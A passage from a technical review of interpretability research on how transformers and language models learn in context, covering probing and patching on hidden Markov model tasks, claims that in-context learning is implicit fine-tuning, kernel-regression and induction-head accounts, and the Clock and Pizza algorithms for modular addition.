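| Non-linear n-gram | Uses the exact combination of the last n symbols | Rises gradually, like the language models' |
| Spectral | Updates a belief using the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples | Often falls and then rises |
| Baum-Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates the hidden Markov model's probabilities | High from very short contexts |

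No candidate matched the language models in every setting. Even within the linear class, the version trained by gradient descent on squared error performed worse than the language models, while two other versions did not. Dai and colleagues ruled out only Baum-Welch, because the language models needed much longer contexts than Baum-Welch to become accurate. This is good evidence against the version they ran, which used the correct number of hidden states as an input. A version that had to estimate this number might also need longer contexts.

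### Constructions and a small transformer

Dai's group then described how a transformer could run each of the three remaining classes. For the n-gram methods, n attention heads copy the last n symbols to one position, where they serve as the features for the linear version. An MLP can turn these features into an indicator for each combination of symbols. To detect BA, it adds 1 if the earlier letter is B and 1 if the later letter is A, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero, so the indicator is 1 only if both letters match. Further layers find earlier occurrences of the current combination, count the symbols that followed, and use the counts to take gradient steps.

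The group also proved that the optimal prediction equals a matrix multiplied by the combination indicators. But this matrix depends on the belief from before the n-symbol window, so it changes at every step. Any predictor can be written this way if the matrix can change freely, so the result only rewrites the optimal prediction in another form. One fixed matrix works well only if the symbols before the window hardly affect the prediction.

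In the spectral construction, attention estimates the frequencies, repeated multiplication inverts the matrix of pair frequencies, and a tree of layers combines the belief updates. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The argument relies on several existing results and contains a small error, because it approximates the inverse of a matrix P by a high power of I − P, when the correct series adds up all the powers. For P = 0.5, the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 2, the correct inverse, while the high powers approach zero. Using the sum should fix the error.

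To find out what training produces, the group trained a transformer with one layer, one head and 64 coordinates on a single hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. It attended mostly to the last six or so symbols. The group then fitted a linear probe R that recovers the last n symbols from the activations after attention, and computed the best linear predictor W_th that uses those symbols as input. If the network applies this predictor, its map W from activations to output scores should be close to W_th R. With n = 8, the difference was near zero.

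A further comparison suggests that attention collects the symbols and the MLP combines them, as in the construction. The network's outputs had a cosine similarity of about 1.0 with the non-linear predictor, while their similarity with the linear predictor fell to about 0.97 for longer windows. The activations after attention were closer to the linear features, with similarities of up to 0.95, than to the combinations, at about 0.76. But this network was trained on a single hidden Markov model and could memorise its probabilities, whereas the language models have to learn them from the context.

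### One probe and three patches

For the language models, the group concentrated on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream. Their probe first reduces a layer's activations to the first k PCA coordinates. Ridge regression then maps these k numbers to the candidate algorithm's intermediate quantity. The group fitted the probe on 80% of the sequences and tested it on the rest.

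They next ran the model on 1,024 pairs of sequences for which the candidate's most probable value differed. In one run of each pair, they altered the activation at one layer and the current position in three ways:

- The full residual patch replaces the whole activation with the one from the other run.
- The principal-subspace patch replaces only its k leading PCA coordinates.
- The probe-inverse patch makes the smallest change that gives the probe the other run's value.

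The third patch is the most specific. If a probe computes 3a + 4b from two coordinates, a and b, the smallest change that raises its output by 10 adds 1.2 to a and 1.6 to b. The group counted a patch as successful if the model's top prediction changed to the one the candidate algorithm computes from the new value.

They compared two settings, both with k = 8. In one, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so good predictions require combining many observations. In the other, the state changes quickly but the latest symbol nearly identifies it, so a bigram predictor is close to optimal.

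| Quantity | Slow states, noisy symbols | Fast states, clear symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's belief | Readable; patches work, but not in layers 0–2 | Readable; patches work |
| Bigram prediction | Readable; patches have almost no effect | Readable; patches work nearly as well as for the belief |
| Spectral belief | Patches work less well than for the n-gram | Patches work |
| Linear n-gram prediction (n = 4) | Patches work best among these three algorithms | Patches work |

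In layers 0 to 2 of the slow, noisy setting, even replacing the entire activation at a single position did not transfer the prediction, although the probe already decoded the belief well. One likely reason is that later layers can still gather the original symbols from all the other positions. When the group instead replaced the activations at the four to six positions before the current one, and left the current one unchanged, the prediction often transferred. The effect was strongest in later layers and with noisy symbols.

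A probe alone would have suggested that the model used bigram statistics in both settings.

OLMo-2-1B also had a readable belief, but none of the three patches made it produce the matching prediction, partly because the model performs poorly on the task. Replacing the whole activation after the last layer always reproduces the other run's output, so if that patch fails, the other run didn't make the oracle's prediction either.

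Dai and colleagues found the strongest causal effects overall for n-gram features. This agrees with the model's predictions. In the slow, noisy setting, they converged to the linear n-gram's by position 64, while the bigram and spectral predictors lagged behind up to position 4,096. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn finite-window approximations that resemble gradient descent. The evidence for a finite window is reasonable, but the patches don't test for gradient descent. The n-gram weights in those experiments came from ridge regression, and the patches would look the same for any method that arrived at similar weights.

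The patches are also weaker evidence for a step match than they may seem, because the patched quantities are so closely related to the output. The oracle's predicted probabilities are a linear function of its belief, and with four states and four symbols, one can usually recover the belief from those probabilities. For the n-gram methods, the group uses "belief" to mean the algorithm's predicted output itself. In late layers, a successful patch may do little more than replace a finished prediction, like the swap that gave 50 in the slope example. Dai's group found that the late layers already represent the model's output symbols, which makes this more likely.

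For the n-gram, the counterpart of the slope is the weight matrix that the algorithm estimates from the context and applies to the latest symbols. The group could read this matrix from the activations, most accurately in the early and late layers, but did not report swapping it. Combining the matrix from one run with the recent symbols of another would give a prediction that matches neither run's, and would be a much better test of the n-gram account.

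### How probes and patches mislead

In a related experiment with three hidden states, a probe using 243 directions could recover the oracle's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The model may not have computed a belief that early. If its first layers only average the recent symbols, giving less weight to older ones, a linear probe can combine those averages into a rough estimate of the belief.

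Dai and colleagues also refitted their probe after randomly reassigning the beliefs to different activations. This control can show whether the probe is flexible enough to fit noise, but not whether it computes the belief from stored symbols, because shuffling also breaks the link between beliefs and symbols. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would be more informative, since any success there would have to come from the symbols and the probe.

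A least-squares probe can also read a quantity from a coordinate that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model uses a coordinate a, which equals the quantity t plus a little noise, but doesn't use a coordinate c, which is exactly 0.01t. Least squares will read t as 100c, with no error. The smallest change that raises this reading by 1 adds 0.01 to c, which doesn't affect the model's output. Ridge regression penalises the coefficient of 100, so it relies on a instead.

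*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this problem in a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, an older language model. Ordinary least-squares probes decoded the quantities well but had no causal effect. Ridge probes had a causal effect when their penalty was chosen for its effect in interventions, but a penalty chosen that way needs testing on new pairs for the intervention to remain an independent check. The probe used by Dai's group is partly protected from this problem because it combines ridge regression with the leading PCA directions, but it can miss a quantity that varies little and still strongly affects later layers.

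Patches can also put a network into a state that no input produces. In the "and" network, h₁ = 0.45 occurs only for the input (true, false) and h₂ = 0.5 only for (false, true), so training never required the right answer when they occur together. The failure still counts against the account, which predicts an answer for every combination, but it's weaker evidence than a failure on ordinary inputs. Geiger's group removed all six failures with a single training update on one such swap. Patching one position in a language model can create a similar problem, because the new activation may not fit the unchanged context around it.

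Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so an intervention needs its own control. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes the directions a probe identified and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions in the same layer. Measuring how far the altered activations are from ordinary ones would also help.

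Replacing a component and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two components each hold 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, and the model answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Copying either component's value from the source run into the base run changes the answer to "yes", so each appears to control the answer. But setting either one to zero in the source run leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases like this and derives the different quantities that the two interventions measure.

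Finally, two candidates may have correlated intermediate quantities. When the latest symbol nearly identifies the hidden state, changing the bigram prediction usually changes the belief too, so patching either one will have the expected effect. The pairs that Dai's group used differed in the value of the candidate being tested, but the other candidates' values may have differed too. In the two-state example, a better pair is AA and BA, which have the same last letter. If the model uses the belief, copying it from the BA run into the AA run should lower the probability of A from 70% to 54%, while under the bigram account it should not change.

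Regression has similar pairs. Inputs 1 and 2 with slope 2 give Xᵀy = 10, and so do inputs 1 and 3 with slope 1. Swapping Xᵀy between these runs should change neither prediction, while swapping the least-squares slope should halve the first and double the second.

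## Tests in pretrained language models

In the regression experiments, every training sequence was a list of examples followed by a query, so the models were trained directly to learn in context. Language models are trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, and they acquire the ability to learn from examples as a by-product. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. One is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights implements gradient descent. The other is that the weights produced by training on text implement gradient descent on any well-defined task. The constructions and the small regressors support only the first.

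### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022; not the group behind the hidden Markov model study) make the best-known argument for the second hypothesis. They argue that a language model with examples in its prompt behaves as if its weights had been trained further on those examples, which is called fine-tuning.

Their argument starts from an identity. When gradient descent trains a linear layer W₀, each training input x_i adds a matrix e_i x_iᵀ to the weights, where e_i is the error signal scaled by the learning rate. For a new input x, the layer then outputs

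(W₀ + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ)x = W₀x + Σ_i e_i (x_i·x).

The last sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai's group applies the identity in reverse. Without the softmax, attention to the example tokens adds Σ_i v_i (k_i·q) to a head's output. This sum equals ΔW q, where ΔW = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ. The group calls the values "meta-gradients" and ΔW an implicit weight update.

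This rewriting puts no condition on the values. Keys of 1 and 2 with values of 2 and 4 give ΔW = 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, and the same keys with values of 7 and −1 give ΔW = 1×7 + 2×(−1) = 5, whether or not either change reduces any error. Von Oswald's construction is more specific because its values contain the residuals of a squared-error problem.

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance" and work out which loss it implies. Using the feature map φ of the exponential kernel, they show that a softmax head with any weights takes one gradient step on

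−(1/ηD) Σ_i v_i·Wφ(k_i),

where D comes from the softmax normalisation. This loss is linear in W, so its gradient is the same however well or badly W fits the examples. It also has no minimum, and further steps would make the weights grow forever. Few people would have this in mind when they hear that a model learns by gradient descent.

The rewriting now covers the MLP as well. Let a be the attention output without the examples and a + δ the output with them, and let W be the first matrix of the MLP. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that the MLP would compute the same thing from a alone if W changed to

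W + (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖².

If W = 4, a = 2 and δ = 1, the changed weight is 6, and both calculations give 12. Dherin's group acknowledges that the hardware never computes the update, that the identity holds even for a network's random starting weights, and that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. The update also depends on the query, so in general no single fine-tuned model would reproduce all the answers. The group separately examined whether the updates serve a useful objective, using small models trained on linear functions.

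### Similarity scores

Dai and colleagues also gathered experimental evidence, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. Each prompt contained up to 32 labelled examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices on the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example.

| Measure (average over datasets) | 1.3B | 2.7B | Comparison |
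|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query to the fine-tuned model's | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 for the original model |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random weights |

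The high score in the first row also needs a baseline. A "correction" is a test item that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. The prompted models got about 76% of all items right, averaged over the datasets, so they would have made roughly three-quarters of these corrections even if their successes were unrelated to fine-tuning's. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model made 91.8% of the corrections and got 92.7% of all items right. The measure also ignores items that prompting gets right and fine-tuning doesn't. On SST2, fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%.

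The group also added a momentum term to attention, by analogy with a standard improvement to gradient descent. This raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%, which the group counted as further support for its explanation. But the term adds a running average of the value vectors that favours recent tokens, which could help for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. As with Scaled Attention in the kernel PCA case, improving an architecture gives only weak evidence about how the original works.

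### What an untrained model scores

Random vectors are a weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any shared structure produces a cosine above zero. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) used a much better baseline by repeating the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt. They also tried a version that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) and layer normalisation but had random weights elsewhere.

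| Model (1.3B, average over five datasets) | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the untrained models score as high as the trained one or higher. The untrained models can't learn in context, so their similarity to fine-tuning must have another source. One plausible source is that prompting and fine-tuning both run the same example text through the same matrices. The trained model could still resemble fine-tuning because its in-context learning works in a similar way, but a score of 0.09 is no evidence that it does.

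Deutch and colleagues state more broadly that untrained models are at least as similar to fine-tuning as trained ones. Their figures for attention weights don't quite support this. The trained model scored higher than the fully random one on three of the five datasets (0.31 against 0.05 at the widest gap) and slightly lower on the other two.

They also found that the original measure for attention outputs can make unrelated changes look similar, because Dai's group rescaled each output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the output without examples is z, and prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with three times the squared length of z. Both new outputs then have length 2‖z‖. After rescaling, the changes are (r − z)/(2‖z‖) and (r′ − z)/(2‖z‖), which share the term −z and so have a cosine of 1/4. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average over six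 datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

### Signals from later layers

Deutch and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call layer causality. Fine-tuning changes a layer using gradients that come back from later layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer has access only to the output of earlier layers, so its computation can't depend on how later layers will use its result.

They therefore tried a variant that makes a prediction from each layer through the model's final output map and updates that layer to improve the prediction. The similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and the group compared them only with ordinary fine-tuning of untrained models. Running the new variant on an untrained model would show whether it passes the test the original failed.

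The objection applies to fine-tuning of the language model itself. In von Oswald's construction, the gradient belongs to a small linear model whose residuals are already in the tokens, so a layer can compute it without information from later layers. Deutch and colleagues stress that the two literatures use "gradient descent" for these very different things, and their results leave open whether pretrained language models run gradient descent on a small linear model.

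### Order, outputs and weights

Shen and colleagues tested LLaMa-7B on four datasets, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, and compared the fine-tuned model's ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. These two sets of tokens consistently overlapped less than the sets produced by two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

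This is evidence against the particular fine-tuning used, which ran for up to 200 passes over at most eight examples. But models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes mostly had little overlap with each other either, so a fair test has to specify the learning rate and the number of steps.

Their argument from the order of the examples is cleaner. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result for any order, but a language model's answer changes with the order, so the two can't be equivalent. Deutch's group replies that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, which makes its result depend on order too. Shen's group had already tried two such methods and found that the prompted model was still more sensitive to order.

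How sensitive sequential gradient descent is to the order of examples depends on the step size. Suppose two conflicting examples have label 2 at x = 1 and x = 2. Taking one step on each example with η = 0.2 gives w = 0.88 in one order and 1.04 in the other, a difference of 0.16. With η = 0.02, the difference is only 0.0016. The language model's greater sensitivity therefore rules out the settings tested, and perhaps all reasonable ones, but not sequential gradient descent in general.

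The group's comparison of weights is less convincing. In von Oswald's construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero at LLaMa's size, and real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But the residual stream has no preferred coordinates, and the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. For example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere into a matrix with four entries of size 0.5, which represents the same linear map. A better test would use properties that rotation doesn't change, such as the matrix's rank.

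### Kernel regression in GPT-J

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that language models predict a label by a weighted vote of the example labels. Their theory concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor of text from hidden Markov models, with one starting state per task. Given enough examples, this predictor identifies the task. Let v(x) list the entries of the matrix that describes how the text x changes the probabilities of the hidden states. The label probability is then a linear function of v(x), and one can recover it by weighting the example labels with the kernel

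K(x_q, x_i) = v(x_q)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v(x_i),

where Σ describes how the features vary together.

In the proof, the prediction is the plain average of K(x_q, x_i) y_i over the examples. This is one preconditioned gradient step from zero, with v(x) in place of x. On the small example from the first section, with v(x) = x and Σ = 2.5, it gives the correct answer, 6. A softmax head can't produce 6 because it averages the labels 2 and 4. Han's group describes the link between the kernel and attention as a loose analogy, and the theorem doesn't involve a transformer.

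*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) summarises the theorem as an approximation that holds as the number of examples grows. This is slightly too strong, because only one of the two terms in the error bound shrinks with more examples. The other doesn't, because the kernel uses Σ from the pretraining text instead of from the task.

Han and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each of its 448 heads, they took the largest attention weight on each example and used those weights to take a weighted vote over the examples' labels. On SST2, the best head's vote matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time and the true label 86.4% of the time.

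Two accurate methods would often agree even if their errors were unrelated, because they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The paper gives GPT-J's accuracy on SST2 as 89.6% in one place and 80.5% in another. If errors were independent, a method that is right 86.4% of the time would agree with the model on 79% of reviews using the first figure, or 72% using the second. So the head seems to share some of the model's mistakes, although the group picked it from 448 heads after seeing their scores.

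They also computed votes with weights from two sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector. The table gives accuracy against the true labels.

| Method | SST2 | Rotten Tomatoes | Hate | Irony | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with examples | 80.5% | 67.1% | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.2% |
| Best head for each task | 78.9% | 69.2% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| One head for all tasks | 76.6% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 44.6% | 46.2% |
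| Sentence encoders | 50.3%, 52.3% | 47.8%, 50.2% | 54.8%, 54.5% | 49.1%, 47.9% | 58.8%, 59.7% |

On the two sets of film reviews, the head's weights clearly contain information that general sentence similarity lacks. On the three sets of tweets, GPT-J's accuracy is close to chance, and the single head does worse than either encoder. The results for a sixth task, MNLI, are hard to believe. One head's vote is reported to be right 80.8% of the time and to agree with the model 62.2% of the time. The model would then have to be right at least 43% of the time, but the model's reported accuracy is 38.3%. The two figures for the head may come from different heads or examples, or one of them may be wrong.

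The group didn't test the most useful rival, a vote in which every example counts equally. If GPT-J tends to repeat the most common label in its prompt, an equal vote would reproduce many of its answers without any kernel. The group also didn't change the head's attention to see whether the model's answer followed. They acknowledge two facts that a weighted vote doesn't explain. Language models' answers can depend on the order of the examples, which kernel regression ignores, and the models often tolerate random labels, which should make kernel regression perform worse.

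### Induction heads as lookup

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before. In the second layer, the query from the new "Ada" matches this information, and the value carries "Lovelace" to the new "Ada" position. A transformer must do the same copying before it can run kernel regression on alternating inputs and labels.

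In kernel regression terms, each earlier token is an input x_i, the token after it is the label y_i, and the kernel is so narrow that only exact matches count. If "Ada" has occurred three times, twice before "Lovelace" and once before "Byron", weighting each occurrence equally gives "Lovelace" two-thirds of the total. This resembles nearest-neighbour prediction except when there is no match. Exact lookup then returns nothing, while a nearest-neighbour method still returns the label of the closest input. A head that matches tokens by similarity of meaning would be closer to nearest-neighbour prediction.

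Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads drive in-context learning. Dai and colleagues summarise their work as saying that the heads refer to abstract patterns earlier in the text, which would go beyond exact lookup. But Han and colleagues point out that Olsson's group defined in-context learning as a fall in the loss at later positions in a text. Completing repeated names would lower that loss without helping a model classify reviews from labelled examples, so evidence about one ability doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

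Classification prompts can distinguish lookup from kernel regression. Suppose every example ends with "Sentiment:" and a label. Exact lookup on that marker gives each example an equal vote, whatever the new review is about. If the labels are positive, positive and negative, the result is positive. Kernel regression could give 80% of the weight to the third example because its review resembles the new one, and answer negative. The simplest induction-head account therefore also predicts the equal vote missing from Han's experiments.

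### Numerical functions in more recent models

GPT-J and LLaMa-7B are now old models. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and several Llama, Gemma and Mistral models for comparison. They gave the models up to 49 noisy examples, written as text, of random functions with one to four inputs. They compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression, which makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression, and with the expected error of copying the nearest example's label.

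The Qwen models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. But a model could match or beat that rule without learning anything about the function, by always answering zero. The paper gives both the functions and the noise a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero has an expected squared error of 0.002. The nearest-neighbour rule copies a label that has its own noise, so its expected squared error is 0.002 even when the neighbour is at exactly the same input.

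The match with Gaussian process regression is more informative, but it involves only outputs, and any good solver for the same problem would produce it. For rapidly varying functions, the models had lower errors than the regression after a few examples. No method can beat Gaussian process regression on average when the regression has the correct kernel and noise level, so the regression was probably not optimal for these functions.

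Akata's group also found that kernels for rough functions explained the models' predictions better than kernels for smooth ones. They then ran the same analysis on real Gaussian process regressors with known kernels. Predictions made with a smooth kernel on smooth functions also came out as more likely under a rough kernel, because rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions. After they corrected for this effect, smoother kernels fitted the language models better in some cases, but the preference for functions that vary over short distances remained.

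## When two accounts fit the same model

The Qwen models that Akata's group tested approached the accuracy of Gaussian process regression. The group could just as well have compared them with kernel ridge regression, which makes the same predictions. Two accounts can fit a model equally well because they describe different procedures that compute the same function, or because they describe the same steps in different terms. A model may also contain several circuits (subsets of its components) that each pass the tests on their own.

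### Estimators that are also Bayesian predictors

Suppose the true weights w come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the label noise has variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the context is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²).

The most probable w minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge regression objective with λ = σ²/τ². The distribution of w given the data is normal, so its most probable value is also its mean. The ridge prediction is therefore the average prediction over all weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the data.

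Kernel ridge regression likewise makes the same prediction as a Bayesian method, Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that sets the covariance between a function's values at any two points. If the noise variance is λ, the labels have covariance matrix K + λI, and their covariances with the function's value at x_q are the kernel values K(x_q, x_i). The standard formula for normal variables then gives the conditional mean at x_q, given the labels, as Σ_i w_i K(x_q, x_i), with w = (K + λI)⁻¹y, which is the kernel ridge prediction. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2018) use this identity in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* to illustrate how closely the Bayesian and non-Bayesian theories are related.

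The Bayesian version also gives the uncertainty of its prediction. In the small example from the first section, with both variances equal to 1, ridge regression predicts 5. The Bayesian predictor gives a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 2.5, of which 1 comes from label noise and 1.5 from not knowing w. If a model outputs a single number, we can't tell from that output whether it computes this variance.

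Neither name specifies the steps. One procedure adds up the whole context, which gives XᵀX = 5 and Xᵀy = 10, and divides 10 by 5 + 1. Another keeps a mean and an uncertainty for w and updates both after each example. The mean starts at 0, moves to 1 after the first example and reaches the same 10/6 after the second. Finding the value 1 in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model uses the second procedure, because a model that predicts after every example has to compute that value anyway. Changing the value would be more informative. If we replace 1 with 3 and leave the uncertainty unchanged, the second procedure ends with w = 14/6 and predicts 7, while the first still predicts 5.

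### What a match to a posterior leaves open

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with a known posterior (the probabilities Bayes' rule gives after seeing the evidence). In one task, a hidden rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one, and the sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions differed from that of the exact posterior by only 0.003 bits on average.

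With four inputs and four outputs, there are 24 possible pairings. If 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 1, two pairings remain, so the output for input 3 is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. A much simpler method crosses off the outputs that have already appeared and divides the probability evenly among the rest. It gives the same probabilities in every context, as long as no input repeats. The near-perfect match therefore doesn't show that the network represents possible pairings. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that the set of outputs seen so far is enough for this task, and say their claim is about the function that the network computes.

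The second task uses hidden Markov models with five states. Every sequence comes from a new model and begins with a description of that model's probabilities. After training on 20 symbols per sequence, a nine-layer transformer matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.000075 bits. The textbook method, the forward algorithm, updates the probabilities of the hidden states once per symbol, and each update needs the previous one's result. In a transformer, one position can use another position's result only in a later layer. If each layer makes one update, nine layers can chain only nine updates, so the network must combine the evidence in some other order or drop the oldest symbols.

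The group also trained a version without attention in its top two layers. This version still matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but its error rose to 1.79 bits at 50 symbols, compared with 0.029 for the full network. Two networks that give almost identical results at the training length can therefore compute very different functions beyond it. In the group's comparison of architectures, Mamba, which carries a running summary forward instead of using attention, came closer to the exact answer than the transformer did (an error of 0.024 bits against 0.049). Agarwal's group describes Mamba's mechanism as qualitatively different from the transformer's.

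The evidence about the transformer's steps is weaker than the evidence that the outputs match. Removing any layer from the pairing network raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that the network needs its layers without showing what they compute. The group also reports that the first layer's keys are unusually close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052 against 0.082 for random vectors. But independent random vectors in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, and most of the difference disappears when the keys are compared with that figure. The keys in the hidden Markov network average 0.061, above the 0.050 expected for its 256 dimensions.

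### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and found that they turn addition into rotation around a circle. The network represents a number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number at which addition wraps around, and k is a whole number. It then uses the trigonometric identity

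cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets the score

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. They measured the loss with only the account's few frequencies k kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. During training, the first loss began to fall and the second to rise well before the network suddenly became accurate on new sums. This is good evidence that the network depends on those frequencies, but another algorithm could use the same circles in a different way.

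Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such an algorithm in a similar one-layer network whose attention was constant, so that it gave both numbers equal weight. The network averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The network then has to double the angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The resulting score is

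Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. The table gives the score of the correct answer on an ordinary 12-hour clock with k = 1.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and gives no information about their sum. Zhong's group used p = 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The network compensates by using several circles. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor in the Pizza score is 0.03 on the circle with k = 3 but 0.93 on the one with k = 17.

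The two algorithms therefore make different predictions about the scores, even in networks that get every sum right.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row compares how a score responds to small changes in each number's vector. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be the same. However, constant attention largely forces this result, so the measurement is evidence against the Clock but doesn't establish the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive measurement. It is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is 0 if the difference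 alone determines the score, as in the Pizza formula.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also keeps one circle at a time and compares all the scores of the constant-attention network with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula perfectly. The 75% is therefore not a sign that the network partly runs the Clock.

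When Zhong's group gradually replaced constant attention with learned attention, the trained networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. Both algorithms need number vectors that form circles, but only 34% of the one-layer networks and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers had near-perfect circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the group left for future study.

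### One description for both algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes Clock and Pizza networks as running the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

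In the networks, each frequency acts much like a divisor. One group of neurons in Zhong's Pizza network has a frequency of 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. The group narrows the answer down to numbers spaced about 4 apart, and groups with other frequencies rule out all but one of them.

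This description is compatible with either the Clock or the Pizza, because it doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs. The description helps predict which answers a network will confuse after losing one frequency, but predicting that a damaged network will fail on numbers opposite each other requires the Pizza formula. The disagreement over Newton's method and accelerated gradient descent is partly of this kind too, since both names can describe the same sequence of updates.

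### Heuristics or trigonometry

Two accounts of how language models do ordinary addition seem incompatible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, attributes arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple features of the numbers or the result. For example, one neuron promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for a pattern of digits.

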